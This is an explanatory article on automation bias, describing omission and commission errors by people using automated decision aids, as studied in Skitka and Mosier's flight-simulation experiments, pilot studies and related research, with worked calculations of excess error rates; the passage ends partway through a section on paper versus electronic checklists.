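# Errors of omission and errors of commission with automated decision aids

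## What omission and commission errors are

An automated decision aid monitors, flags, recommends or drafts while a person makes the final decision. Examples include a cockpit computer that announces faults, software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and an assistant that proposes the next lines of a program. These aids are usually right, but when one fails, the person using it can make two kinds of error. An omission error happens when the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when the person follows the aid's wrong directive or suggestion although other available evidence contradicts it.

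The two terms took on this meaning in the 1990s, in research on cockpit automation. Much of that research came from a psychology group at the University of Illinois at Chicago and its collaborator Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center.

### The original definitions

The aviation industry and its regulators had promoted automation as a way to eliminate pilot error. In *Automation*, the Illinois group's final report to NASA, Linda Skitka accepted that it mostly worked, but worried that automated aids might also create "new types of, and different opportunities for, human errors". Errors of omission and commission were two of these new types.

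In Skitka's wording, an omission error occurs when people "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it". A commission error occurs when people follow an aid's instruction without "verifying it against other available information", or even though other sources contradict it.

Both errors result from automation bias, the use of an aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) quote Mosier and her colleagues' definition of automation bias as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so automation bias is a habit, and it produces the two errors when the aid is wrong. An operator who never looks at the gauges makes no error on a day when the aid works perfectly, so researchers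 can only see the habit in the error counts if the aid sometimes fails.

Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both operators who never consult the other evidence and operators who see that it contradicts the machine but follow the machine anyway. To separate the two, Skitka's group wrote scenarios that gave reliability figures, such as 99%, 80% and 50%, for both the computer and the ordinary gauges. Anyone who followed the computer when it was less reliable than the gauges must have discounted the gauges rather than overlooked them. The difference matters because a display that makes the contradicting evidence easier to see can help only people who had not seen it.

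The words "other available" also matter, because a person who follows an aid into a mistake has not made a commission error if the aid was the only source of information. In Skitka's laboratory task, participants also had gauges, and the experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. People outside the laboratory seldom have an infallible source to check against. A radiologist who accepts the software's reading over her own is choosing between two fallible sources, and only a later biopsy or scan will show whether she chose badly.

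A related term, complacency, means monitoring an automated system less than one should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely used review, reports that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, and that it occurs in experts as well as novices.

### How an aid can fail

An aid can fail to report a real problem, report a problem that does not exist, or detect a real problem but give the wrong directive for it.

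| How the aid fails | State of the world | Error it invites | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (a false negative) | A problem is present | Omission: the person misses the problem too | A gauge enters its red zone and no message appears |
| False positive | No problem is present | Commission: the person acts on a problem that does not exist | A message reports a gauge in the red zone when it is not |
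| Wrong directive for a real problem | A problem is present, but it needs another response | Commission: the person takes the wrong action | Software recognises an infection and recommends the wrong drug |

Skitka uses the false positive as an example of an opportunity for a commission error. A wrong directive does more damage than the table can show, because the person who follows it also fails to take the right action.

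A single output can also contain more than one failure. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-detection experiment in which the AI sometimes missed a target and highlighted an unaffected area in the same case. This did more harm than a miss and a false alarm added together. One plausible reason is that a wrong highlight draws the eye away from the actual fault, making the miss harder to notice.

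The harm from each kind of failure depends on the setting. On a driverless train, according to the same paper, failing to detect a person on the track usually results in a death, while a false alarm causes needless braking and perhaps a delay. A designer will therefore set the aid to alert on slight evidence, which produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

### Counting only what the aid adds

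An operator who misses a red gauge while the aid is silent might have missed it without the aid too. To attribute such misses to automation, researchers need a control condition in which people do the same task, with the same events, without the aid. Skitka's group made this comparison with students. On the six events that the aid did not flag, students who had the aid missed far more events than students who did not.

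The quantity of interest is the excess error rate:

$$\text{excess error rate} = P(\text{error} \mid \text{aid present and failing}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{no aid, same events})$$

In a hypothetical plant with 100 faults a year, the aid flags 80 and fails to flag 20. Operators working with the aid miss 8 of those 20 (40%), while operators working without it miss 3 (15%). The excess error rate is therefore 25 percentage points. Five of the eight misses are caused by the aid, and the other three would have happened without it.

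It matters that both groups face the same events because, outside the laboratory, the faults that an aid misses tend to be faint ones that people also miss. If the operators without the aid had missed 7 of the 20 events instead of 3, the excess would have fallen to 5 points, even though the operators with the aid performed the same. Readers cannot distinguish these two situations if a study reports only the 40%.

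A large excess also doesn't mean that the plant should remove the aid. Suppose that on the 80 flagged faults, operators with the aid miss 2 and those without it miss 12. The aided operators then miss 10 fewer of the flagged faults but 5 more of the faults the aid doesn't flag, so over the whole year they miss 10 faults and the unaided operators miss 15.

Commission errors are harder to fit into this scheme. Skitka held that they are "only logically possible" with an aid present, since nobody can follow a directive that does not exist, so Skitka's group reported a commission rate with no control rate to subtract. But people can take the same wrong action without a directive. An unaided operator can press the reset button when nothing is wrong, and an unaided doctor can prescribe the wrong drug. If a study counts those actions in the control condition, the formula works for commission errors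 as well. In a simple gauge task the unaided rate is probably close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. In medicine it may be large, and leaving it out would attribute to the aid mistakes that doctors make on their own.

### An older meaning of the same words

Engineers already used "omission" and "commission" in a different sense in human reliability analysis, the practice of estimating how often operators err. Alexander (1998) describes this older sense in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, a master's thesis on aviation incident reports. An omission is a failure to perform a required step or an entire required task. A commission is an action that the operator performs in the wrong way or at the wrong time. It may be a selection error (the wrong control or tool), a sequence error (the right steps in the wrong order) or a time error.

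These definitions do not mention decision aids. They sort errors by what the operator visibly did, whatever the cause. Alexander maps them onto a classification by the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, which sorts errors by the stage of thought that failed. A mistake is a wrong intention, a slip is a right intention badly carried out, and a lapse is a required action that the operator forgets. In Alexander's scheme, omissions are lapses, and commissions include slips and mistakes.

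The two vocabularies often agree, because a person who misses an unflagged problem usually does nothing and a person who obeys a wrong directive usually does something. They come apart in cases like these:

- A student in Skitka's task sees a gauge turn red without any message from the aid, and presses the wrong button. In the older sense this is a commission, a selection error. Skitka's group did not count it as an omission error, because any response at all showed that the student had noticed the event. It was not a commission error either, since there was no directive to follow.
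- A computer wrongly advises a driver to carry on, and the driver carries on. In the older sense the driver omitted a required action. In the newer sense the driver followed a wrong directive and made a commission error. Skitka's car scenario varied exactly this, whether the computer recommended action or inaction.

In the older tradition, Alexander predicted that people would catch their own commissions more easily than their omissions, because an action usually has a visible result that the operator can compare with what he intended, while an omitted action leaves nothing to look at. The same reasoning applies to automated aids, since a wrong directive appears on the screen, where a person can check it, but a silent aid gives the person nothing to check.

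Moral psychologists use the words in yet another way, to distinguish harm caused by acting from harm allowed by not acting, which many people judge less severely.

### Overriding a correct alert

An aid may also report a real problem, and the person may dismiss the report. The problem then goes unhandled, as it does after an omission error, and writers sometimes group the two together. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on complacency, describes errors of omission as "failure to act on an accurate signal". Under the definition by Skitka and Mosier's group, this is not an omission error, because the aid reported the problem.

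A person who overrides a correct alert trusts the alert too little, a pattern researchers call disuse, whereas a person who makes an omission error trusts the aid's silence too much. People often learn disuse from the aid's own record. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly and less often, which is known as the "cry wolf" phenomenon. Training people to be warier of the aid may well reduce omission errors but make overrides of correct alerts more common, and a study that counts both as missed problems would not detect this tradeoff.

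### Reliance and compliance

Researchers who study alarms describe the same behaviour as reliance and compliance, two forms of response to a warning system. The terms are usually credited to Joachim Meyer. His article *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* uses the example of a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can cause engine failure. A pilot relies on the system by leaving the carburettor alone because there is no warning, and complies with it by acting on a warning when one appears.

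Reliance is trusting the aid's silence, and compliance is acting on its alarm. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of research on trust in automation, recommends these terms because both refer to observable behaviour, without assuming trust or any other state of mind behind it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, another review, instead treats reliance as a passive form of compliance, and describes its usual measure as compliance with "non-alerts" over a block of time.

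Neither behaviour is an error in itself. Reliance turns into an omission error when the silence is a false negative, and compliance turns into a commission error when the alarm or directive is wrong and other evidence showed it. Some amount of both is what a sensible person would choose, and signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint sign is real, can give the amount. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, state the best threshold for a person working alone as

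$$\beta^{*} = \frac{1-P_S}{P_S}\times\frac{V_{TN}-V_{FP}}{V_{TP}-V_{FN}}$$

Here $P_S$ is the probability that a problem is present. The four $V$ terms are the values of correctly passing a normal case, raising a false alarm, catching a problem and missing one. Reporting a problem makes sense only if what the person sees is at least $\beta^{*}$ times as likely when there is a problem as when there is none. With an aid, the person replaces $P_S$ with the probability of a problem given an alarm, or given no alarm.

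In an invented example, 10 of 100 cases contain a problem and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the second fraction equals 1. A person working alone should then use a threshold of 90/10 = 9. The aid correctly flags 9 of the 10 problems and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 normal cases. Of the 18 alarms, 9 are real, so after an alarm the threshold drops to 9/9 = 1. Of the 82 cases the aid doesn't flag, one contains a problem, so when there is no alarm the threshold rises to 81/1 = 81.

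When the aid is silent, a perfectly rational person will therefore ignore some signs that she would have acted on alone, namely all those with a ratio between 9 and 81. After a false alarm, she will act on some signs that she would otherwise have ignored. Her excess error rate is above zero for both kinds of error, even though she has made the best use of the aid. This calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the aid's. An excess error rate is thus evidence that the aid changed what people did, but it isn't enough to show that they used the aid badly. Skitka's laboratory task provided the further evidence needed, because its gauges were never wrong, so anyone who read them could tell the right response whatever the aid reported. The students' only remaining defence is that reading the gauges took attention away from their other tasks.

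People adjust only partly to the quality of an aid. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students judged visual signals with the help of a warning indicator whose validity differed between conditions. They partly adapted their responses to the validity of the warnings, but kept responding to warnings with no validity until the end of the experiment.

The kind of failure people witness also affects which behaviour changes. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, operators who see an aid miss problems check on it more often, so reliance falls, while operators who see many false alarms verify each alarm before responding, so compliance falls. These effects are not entirely separate, so a designer cannot treat omission and commission as fully independent problems. The same review reports that when fewer than about three in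 four alarms are real, people also spend excessive time monitoring the system, so false alarms weaken trust in the system even when it is silent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a study of road-hazard warnings, cites an experiment in which false alarms proved better than perfect alarms because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

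## The student flight simulation that measured both errors

The laboratory task with the infallible gauges comes from an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple computer simulation for course credit, half with an automated aid and half without. Skitka describes it as the first of five studies in the final report to NASA, and the journal version is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Both groups faced the same events, so comparing them gives the excess rate of omission errors with the aid. The aid also issued wrong directives, so the experiment measures how often the students who used it made commission errors.

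### A hundred events in eight flights

Each student sat alone at a computer and flew eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds. NASA's Ames Research Center had developed the program, which imitated the tracking and monitoring work of an airline cockpit on a screen with four quadrants.

In one quadrant, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting target circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task was continuous and took the most attention. In another, a pink square moved across a map, and whenever it touched a red or blue triangle, the student had to press the button of that colour to simulate reporting a position to the ground. A third quadrant held the gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press its button before it returned to normal. When three gauges turned red at once, the student had to press a single reset button instead. The fourth quadrant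 showed messages from the aid, which announced each event and recommended a response. Students in the control condition had no aid and were not told about one.

The eight trials contained 100 events, or about one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no directive for six and gave a wrong directive for another six. Skitka's group spread both kinds of failure evenly over map events, single gauges and three-gauge resets.

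### Errors when the aid failed

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unflagged events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). The difference of 38 percentage points is about one and a half times the standard deviation (the typical spread between students in the same group).

The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, although the gauges or the map showed that each one was wrong. Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, only one followed none of the wrong directives, and nine followed all six.

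In the NASA report's discussion of these results, Skitka writes that the aided students were 65% accurate on the unflagged events, but the averages in the same report give 59%, since the students missed 2.44 of the six events and detected 3.56. Aviation Today's account of the journal article reports an omission rate of 41%, which matches the averages. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, copied into the wrong sentence.

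Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better:

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the unaided total minus the other two unaided figures. It probably reflects the scoring more than the students' skill, because students without an aid had no directives to follow and so could not lose a point on these events.

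Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their journal article that participants without automation outperformed those with it. This is true for the twelve events on which the aid failed, but not for the whole session, so a reader of the abstract alone would get the wrong idea of the aid's overall effect.

The aid still helped less than it should have. A student who obeyed every message and never looked at the gauges or the map would have scored 88, because the aid was right on 88 events. The aided students averaged 88.67, although they also had infallible instruments. They could have scored close to 100 by using both the aid and the instruments.

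The aid may have helped mainly by telling students which button to press, and little by alerting them to events. Skitka's group accepted any response to the unflagged events, but only correct responses to the 88 ordinary ones. The unaided students responded to 97% of the unflagged events and responded correctly to 82% of the ordinary ones. If the two kinds of event were equally easy to notice, the unaided students noticed nearly all the ordinary events too, and most of their errors on those were wrong responses.

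### What the students believed about the aid

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain these errors. In a questionnaire after the session, they estimated on average that the aid had caught 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been right. The true figure was 94% for both.

Students who agreed that the aid had helped them respond accurately, or that it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.66, with the highest between off-loading responsibility and commission errors. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid's directives were wrong made fewer errors (−0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions). In the summary of these results, Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid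 most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations show the reverse.

These correlations come from 39 people who answered after the task, so the direction of cause is unclear. A student who checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes and rated it lower for that reason.

Neglecting the gauges might also have been excusable if it had helped the students steer, but the aided students tracked the target, their main task, no better than the unaided ones. They rated the session just as difficult and reported just as much effort.

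### How unreliable the aid could be before it did harm

The aid failed on 12% of events and still raised the total score by five points. The figures in the table can also be used to estimate how often the aid could fail before it no longer raised the score.

On each event that the aid handled correctly, aided students gained 12.7 percentage points over unaided ones. On each event that it failed to flag they lost 37.7 points, and on each wrong directive they lost 65.3. If the two kinds of failure are equally common, the average loss is 51.5 points. With $f$ as the share of events on which the aid fails, the aid's net advantage in percentage points is

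$$A(f) = 12.7\,(1-f) - 51.5\,f$$

At $f = 0.12$ this gives 5.0, which matches the difference between 88.67 and 83.68. The advantage falls to zero at

$$f^{*} = \frac{12.7}{12.7+51.5} \approx 0.20$$

So an aid that failed on about one event in five would have left the students no better off than no aid. That break-even rate depends on the type of failure, and would be 25% if every failure were a missing prompt and 16% if every failure were a wrong directive.

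The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **Students would behave the same with a worse aid.** They probably wouldn't. The students in Meyer's warning experiment adapted partly to the validity of the warnings, and people who saw the aid fail on every fifth event would probably check the gauges more often. This would push the break-even point up.
- **The scores on the three kinds of event are comparable.** The lenient scoring on the failure events flatters both groups, and the unaided group more in absolute terms. If the unaided students had really been right on 82% of the failure events, as on the ordinary ones, and the aided scores shrank in proportion, the break-even point would be about 23%.
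- **Every error costs the same.** If an error on a failure event cost 1.8 times as much as an error on an ordinary event, the benefit would already have vanished at the 12% failure rate of the experiment. This assumption is the weakest of the three outside the laboratory, since the rare event that an aid misses may well be the serious one.

### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Skitka's group then tested whether the errors could be reduced. They recruited 144 students for a shorter version of the same task, with four flights instead of eight, in which the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared the monitoring and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

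Adding a second person could plausibly have helped or hurt. Two people have two chances to notice a red gauge, and people often work harder when others are present. But people also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

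Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters taught the first group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and the second group that they must. They taught the third group the same as the second, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid each. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid.

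Across all conditions, the crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" reminder made a significant difference to either error. The reminder came with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check.

If two students monitored independently and each missed 31% of the unflagged events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and the average would fall from 1.85 misses to about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would very probably have detected a fall that large, so the null result for pairs means the two students were not monitoring independently. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit, such as half an error per crew.

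Training did affect commission errors. Crews that had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews told to verify and 3.84 for crews with ordinary training. Even the crews that had learned what a commission error was and how to prevent it followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

Skitka reports an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80 for this result. But the averages and standard deviations in the same report, with 32 crews per kind of training, imply a value of about 3.8. With that value, training that explained the errors still did better than ordinary training, but its advantage over simply telling crews to verify is too small to be reliable.

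Accounts of this study also differ on which error the training reduced. In both the NASA report and the journal article on the study, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. According to the abstract of a 1998 conference paper, training reduced omission errors. Since the NASA report also gives the averages for each group, the abstract probably has "omission" where it should have "commission".

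This study is weak evidence that training leaves omission errors unchanged. Training cut commission errors by about a third. A cut of the same proportion in omission errors would have been about 0.6 of an event, and with 32 crews in each group, the study had roughly a one in four chance of detecting it. It would still make sense for training to help more with commission errors, since even a forewarned student has nothing to check when the aid is silent.

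The participants in both experiments were undergraduates who had never flown, and those in the first had two five-minute practice runs. The results show that an aid can cause people to miss events they would otherwise notice, but not how often trained operators do so or whether experience protects them. The students had little to lose by being wrong, which may have made them careless. But in the first experiment the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, so they had far more reminders to be careful than an airliner crew would get. The first difference would tend to raise the error rate and the second to lower it, and the student data don't show which effect is stronger. Airline pilots in a simulator also followed a false engine-fire warning, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

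### Failing to look or discounting

Students who followed wrong directives may not have looked at the gauges, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, or they may have seen that the gauges contradicted the computer and followed it anyway, which is discounting. The flight task could not distinguish these explanations because the program recorded button presses and joystick movements, which are the same in both cases.

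The written scenarios showed participants both sources. If they still preferred the computer, that would suggest they were discounting the other source, but if the preference disappeared, the more likely explanation would be that participants in the simulation had failed to look at it.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down. The gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After confirming that they understood this, the students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the situation, which varied in the reliability of the computer, the reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

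The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither source. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference.

The individual scores, however, clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka takes this to mean that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges, but the design of the scenario suggests a simpler explanation. The two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 versions. In the other 12, a student who always followed the more reliable source would choose the computer six times and the gauges six times, for a net score of zero. If that student also chose the computer every time the sources were equally reliable, the final score would be 6/18, or +0.33. Choosing the gauges every time would make it −0.33. The two clusters are therefore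 what one would expect from students who followed the reliability figures and consistently favoured one source when the two were tied, and favouring either source in a tie is not an error.

The 69 students given a scenario about a car and the 61 given one about a nuclear power plant also showed no average preference for the computer, with mean scores of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concludes that commission errors, like omission errors, come from a failure to look.

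That conclusion goes further than the scenarios can support. The text gave students the gauge readings and pointed out the conflict, stating that the gauges indicated something "in contrast to" the computer. Little changed between questions except the reliability percentages and the risk, which invited students to compare the percentages. They also had no target to track, no ten-second limit and no plane to lose. The results show that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when the problem is set out for them, but not what the students in the flight task were doing when they pressed the wrong button. The scenarios also cannot measure omission errors, because each question tells students what the gauges indicate.

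### A preference for doing something

The car and nuclear scenarios also tested another explanation, that students might have preferred to act whatever the source of the advice. In the flight task, the aid's directives always called for an action, while the gauge readings often meant that no action was needed.

To test this, Skitka's group told half the students that the computer had reported a problem while the gauges looked normal, and told the other half the reverse. In the car scenario, following the source that reported a problem meant stopping the car at once. In the nuclear scenario, it meant an emergency shutdown, which could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours.

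Students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the nuclear scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it indicated a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges did. In the car scenario, this preference was strongest when the two sources were equally reliable, but it also had a significant effect in five of the six combinations where their reliability differed.

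Risk changed the size of the effect. In the car scenario, students were more willing to stop in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one, where they showed no preference for stopping. In the nuclear scenario, the preference for a shutdown was stronger when failing to act could release radioactivity.

Skitka describes this as a bias that leads people to make less rational choices. In some cases it may be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time report that all is well. If overheating and normal operation were equally likely beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the odds in favour of overheating are

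$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

which is a probability of about 31%. The gauges are more likely to be right, but shutting down is still the better choice if a release of radioactivity is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. Most people would think it far worse than that. The scenarios never stated how common overheating was. If it were rare, the case for a shutdown would be much weaker, so the students' answers can't be marked right or wrong without guessing what they assumed.

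The preference for action also makes the commission rate in the flight task harder to interpret. Some of the 3.92 errors may reflect a readiness to press a button whenever anything suggests it, and a warning from a human colleague might have had the same effect. But this preference can't explain the errors in cases Skitka mentions where three gauges were red and the aid told students to press a button other than reset. The gauges and the aid both called for action, and students who followed the aid chose the wrong action. Comparing these cases with the false alarms would show how much the preference for action contributed, but Skitka gives only the combined figure and leaves the question to future experiments.

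### Recording what people check

To tell whether people failed to look at the evidence or saw it and discounted it, researchers need a record of what they looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnose its faults. Tank levels, flow readings and history graphs were hidden until a student clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. The log therefore showed whether each student had opened everything needed to test the aid's diagnosis.

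The students trained for four and a half hours and passed a test before the experiment. The experimenters warned those with an aid to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, an error rate of 7%. The error rate was therefore 36 percentage points higher with the aid. Unlike the flight task, this experiment had a control rate for commission errors.

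Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had not opened all the necessary readings, but the other 11 had. Failure to open the readings therefore accounts for fewer than half of these errors.

The timing of their clicks suggests that the 11 are not clear cases of discounting. Students who caught the aid's mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues infer that many of them went through the checking routine without taking in what the readings meant, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". This explanation falls between the two that Skitka contrasted. A written scenario could not have detected the effect, because anyone reading the scenario learns from it that the readings conflict.

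Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the inference from timing is indirect. In a second experiment with 88 students, they therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to each other. Students who had opened everything but couldn't report the contradiction had checked inattentively, while those who could report it but had followed the aid anyway had discounted it. Manzey and colleagues conclude that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, inattentive checking or discounting a contradiction.

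So discounting does happen, and the scenario studies dismissed it too quickly. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that an earlier study by Skitka's own group had found signs of it: people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer's recommendation that contradicted information in front of them. Skitka's group argued that such beliefs matter most when the evidence is easy to get, and that attention matters more when the evidence takes effort to find. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the person knows of it and follows the aid anyway.

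The students who checked the readings but apparently did not notice that they contradicted the aid fit neither label well. Weak automation bias involves not consulting the evidence, and strong automation bias involves following the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicts it. Requiring these students to open every reading before accepting a diagnosis would not have helped, since they had already done so. They needed a reason to interpret the readings themselves, such as having to enter their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's.

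## Airline pilots and a false engine-fire warning

Mosier and Skitka's group also tested airline pilots, in an experiment published in 1998. The pilots flew airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, so they used automated aids in their daily work. Each flew a simulated trip alone from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays that Aviation Today describes as very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

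At some points in the flights the automation went wrong without an alert, so only pilots who checked other sources could notice. Pilots made omission errors here, as the students had. But no pilots in the study flew the same events without the aids, so it is unknown how many of these misses the automation caused.

Some of the misses may not reflect automation bias. An airliner's automation is harder to check than the students' gauges. It works in several modes, which pilots often understand incompletely, and its displays may show little of what it is doing or why. Even a pilot who looks carefully can therefore miss a problem.

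### The fire message

To test for commission errors, the experimenters programmed the cockpit's alerting display to show a false engine-fire warning. Before the flights, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check for an engine fire.

Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a message on this display was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

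The pilots could therefore state the right rule but still broke it. This doesn't show that they are more prone to commission errors than the students. The students' 65% is an average over six directives about routine events, while the pilots' figure comes from a single message about one of the most frightening things that can happen on a flight.

The questionnaire is also weaker evidence than it seems. The pilots answered it on the ground, with no engine to manage, after a briefing that had listed the other indicators. Some may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Their answers do show that they knew the other indicators mattered, which rules out simple ignorance.

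### Signs that pilots remembered but had not seen

When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, many recalled indications that they would have expected with a real fire, although the simulator had shown only the warning message. This effect is known as phantom memory.

False memory may explain how pilots could break a rule they sincerely held. A pilot who believes she saw the engine temperature rise thinks she followed the rule. If so, reminding her of the rule will do little good.

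The pilots gave these accounts after the flight, however, so the false memories could have formed during the emergency or afterward. A pilot may have glanced at the indicators and thought they confirmed the fire, or she may never have looked and later filled in what usually accompanies a fire.

Phantom memory also makes it harder to learn from people's own accounts why they erred. Manzey and colleagues questioned their students right after the decision, but investigators of a real incident often interview the crew much later. If the pilots report that several instruments confirmed the warning, the investigators should check this against the flight recorder before concluding that the instruments were faulty.

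### Feeling accountable

The group also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, expecting them to check the automation more carefully, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

The second finding is a correlation that the researchers looked for after seeing the planned comparison fail. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case feeling accountable does not cause the checking. Pilots may also have rated their sense of responsibility more highly because they had just caught an automation error.

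The failed comparison doesn't prove that accountability is useless. Airline pilots regularly fly simulators while examiners watch, so they may have felt fully accountable in every condition, in which case the experimenters' instructions would have added little. But the result is evidence against the idea that an employer can reduce these errors just by telling trained professionals that it will hold them accountable.

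### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airliners normally carry two pilots, so errors by a pilot flying alone might overstate the danger. The group therefore ran another simulation at Ames with two-pilot professional crews, alongside the student experiment on pairs. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these crews.

The simulation had no matching group of professional pilots who flew alone, as Skitka acknowledges, so it could not show whether a second pilot might have prevented some errors. Comparing the crews with the solo pilots of the earlier experiment would be a poor substitute, because any difference could come from the pilots or the flights instead of the crew size. The only controlled comparison used students, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals.

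### Paper and electronic checklists

An earlier simulator study had raised the concern that automation discourages pilots from looking at their instruments. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews who used a paper checklist with crews who used one of two electronic checklists. Aviation Today reports that 25% of the crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment. It attributes the study to "other researchers", but Mosier was the first author, so the study isn't independent support for her later work.

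Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, analysed video recordings of the same flights and describes them in detail. Twenty-four pilots from one airline formed twelve crews, and each crew trained in the simulator for a day before flying several short legs. The experimenters assigned four crews at random to each checklist:

- **Paper.** One pilot read the items from a card, or from a booklet for emergencies.
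- **Manual-sensed.** One pilot touched each item on a screen, and the system then checked whether the crew had completed it.
- **Auto-sensed.** The system checked the items by itself, and the pilot dealt only with those that were incomplete or that it could not sense, about 30% of the total.

On the last leg, the experimenters warned the crews of birds near the runway at San Francisco. Soon after take-off, a fire warning for the left engine came on for nine seconds. Both engines lost power, but the right one was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust. According to Mosier's account, the electronic fire checklist appeared automatically and listed the steps for shutting down the left engine. The electronic aids displayed nothing about the right engine, although its gauges showed that it was deteriorating rapidly.

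The aid therefore failed in two ways, by giving a doubtful directive for one engine and no information about the other. A crew that followed the directive would be left with only the engine that was barely working.

The table shows the crews' shutdown decisions and two other measures from Segal. Segal combines the shutdowns for the two electronic checklists, five crews out of eight, so the figure for the manual-sensed crews comes from subtracting the 75% of auto-sensed crews that shut down an engine.

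| Checklist | Crews | Shut down the left engine | Among the six fastest to land | Observer's rating of communication and decisions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.88 |
| Manual-sensed | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.83 |
| Auto-sensed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4.3 |

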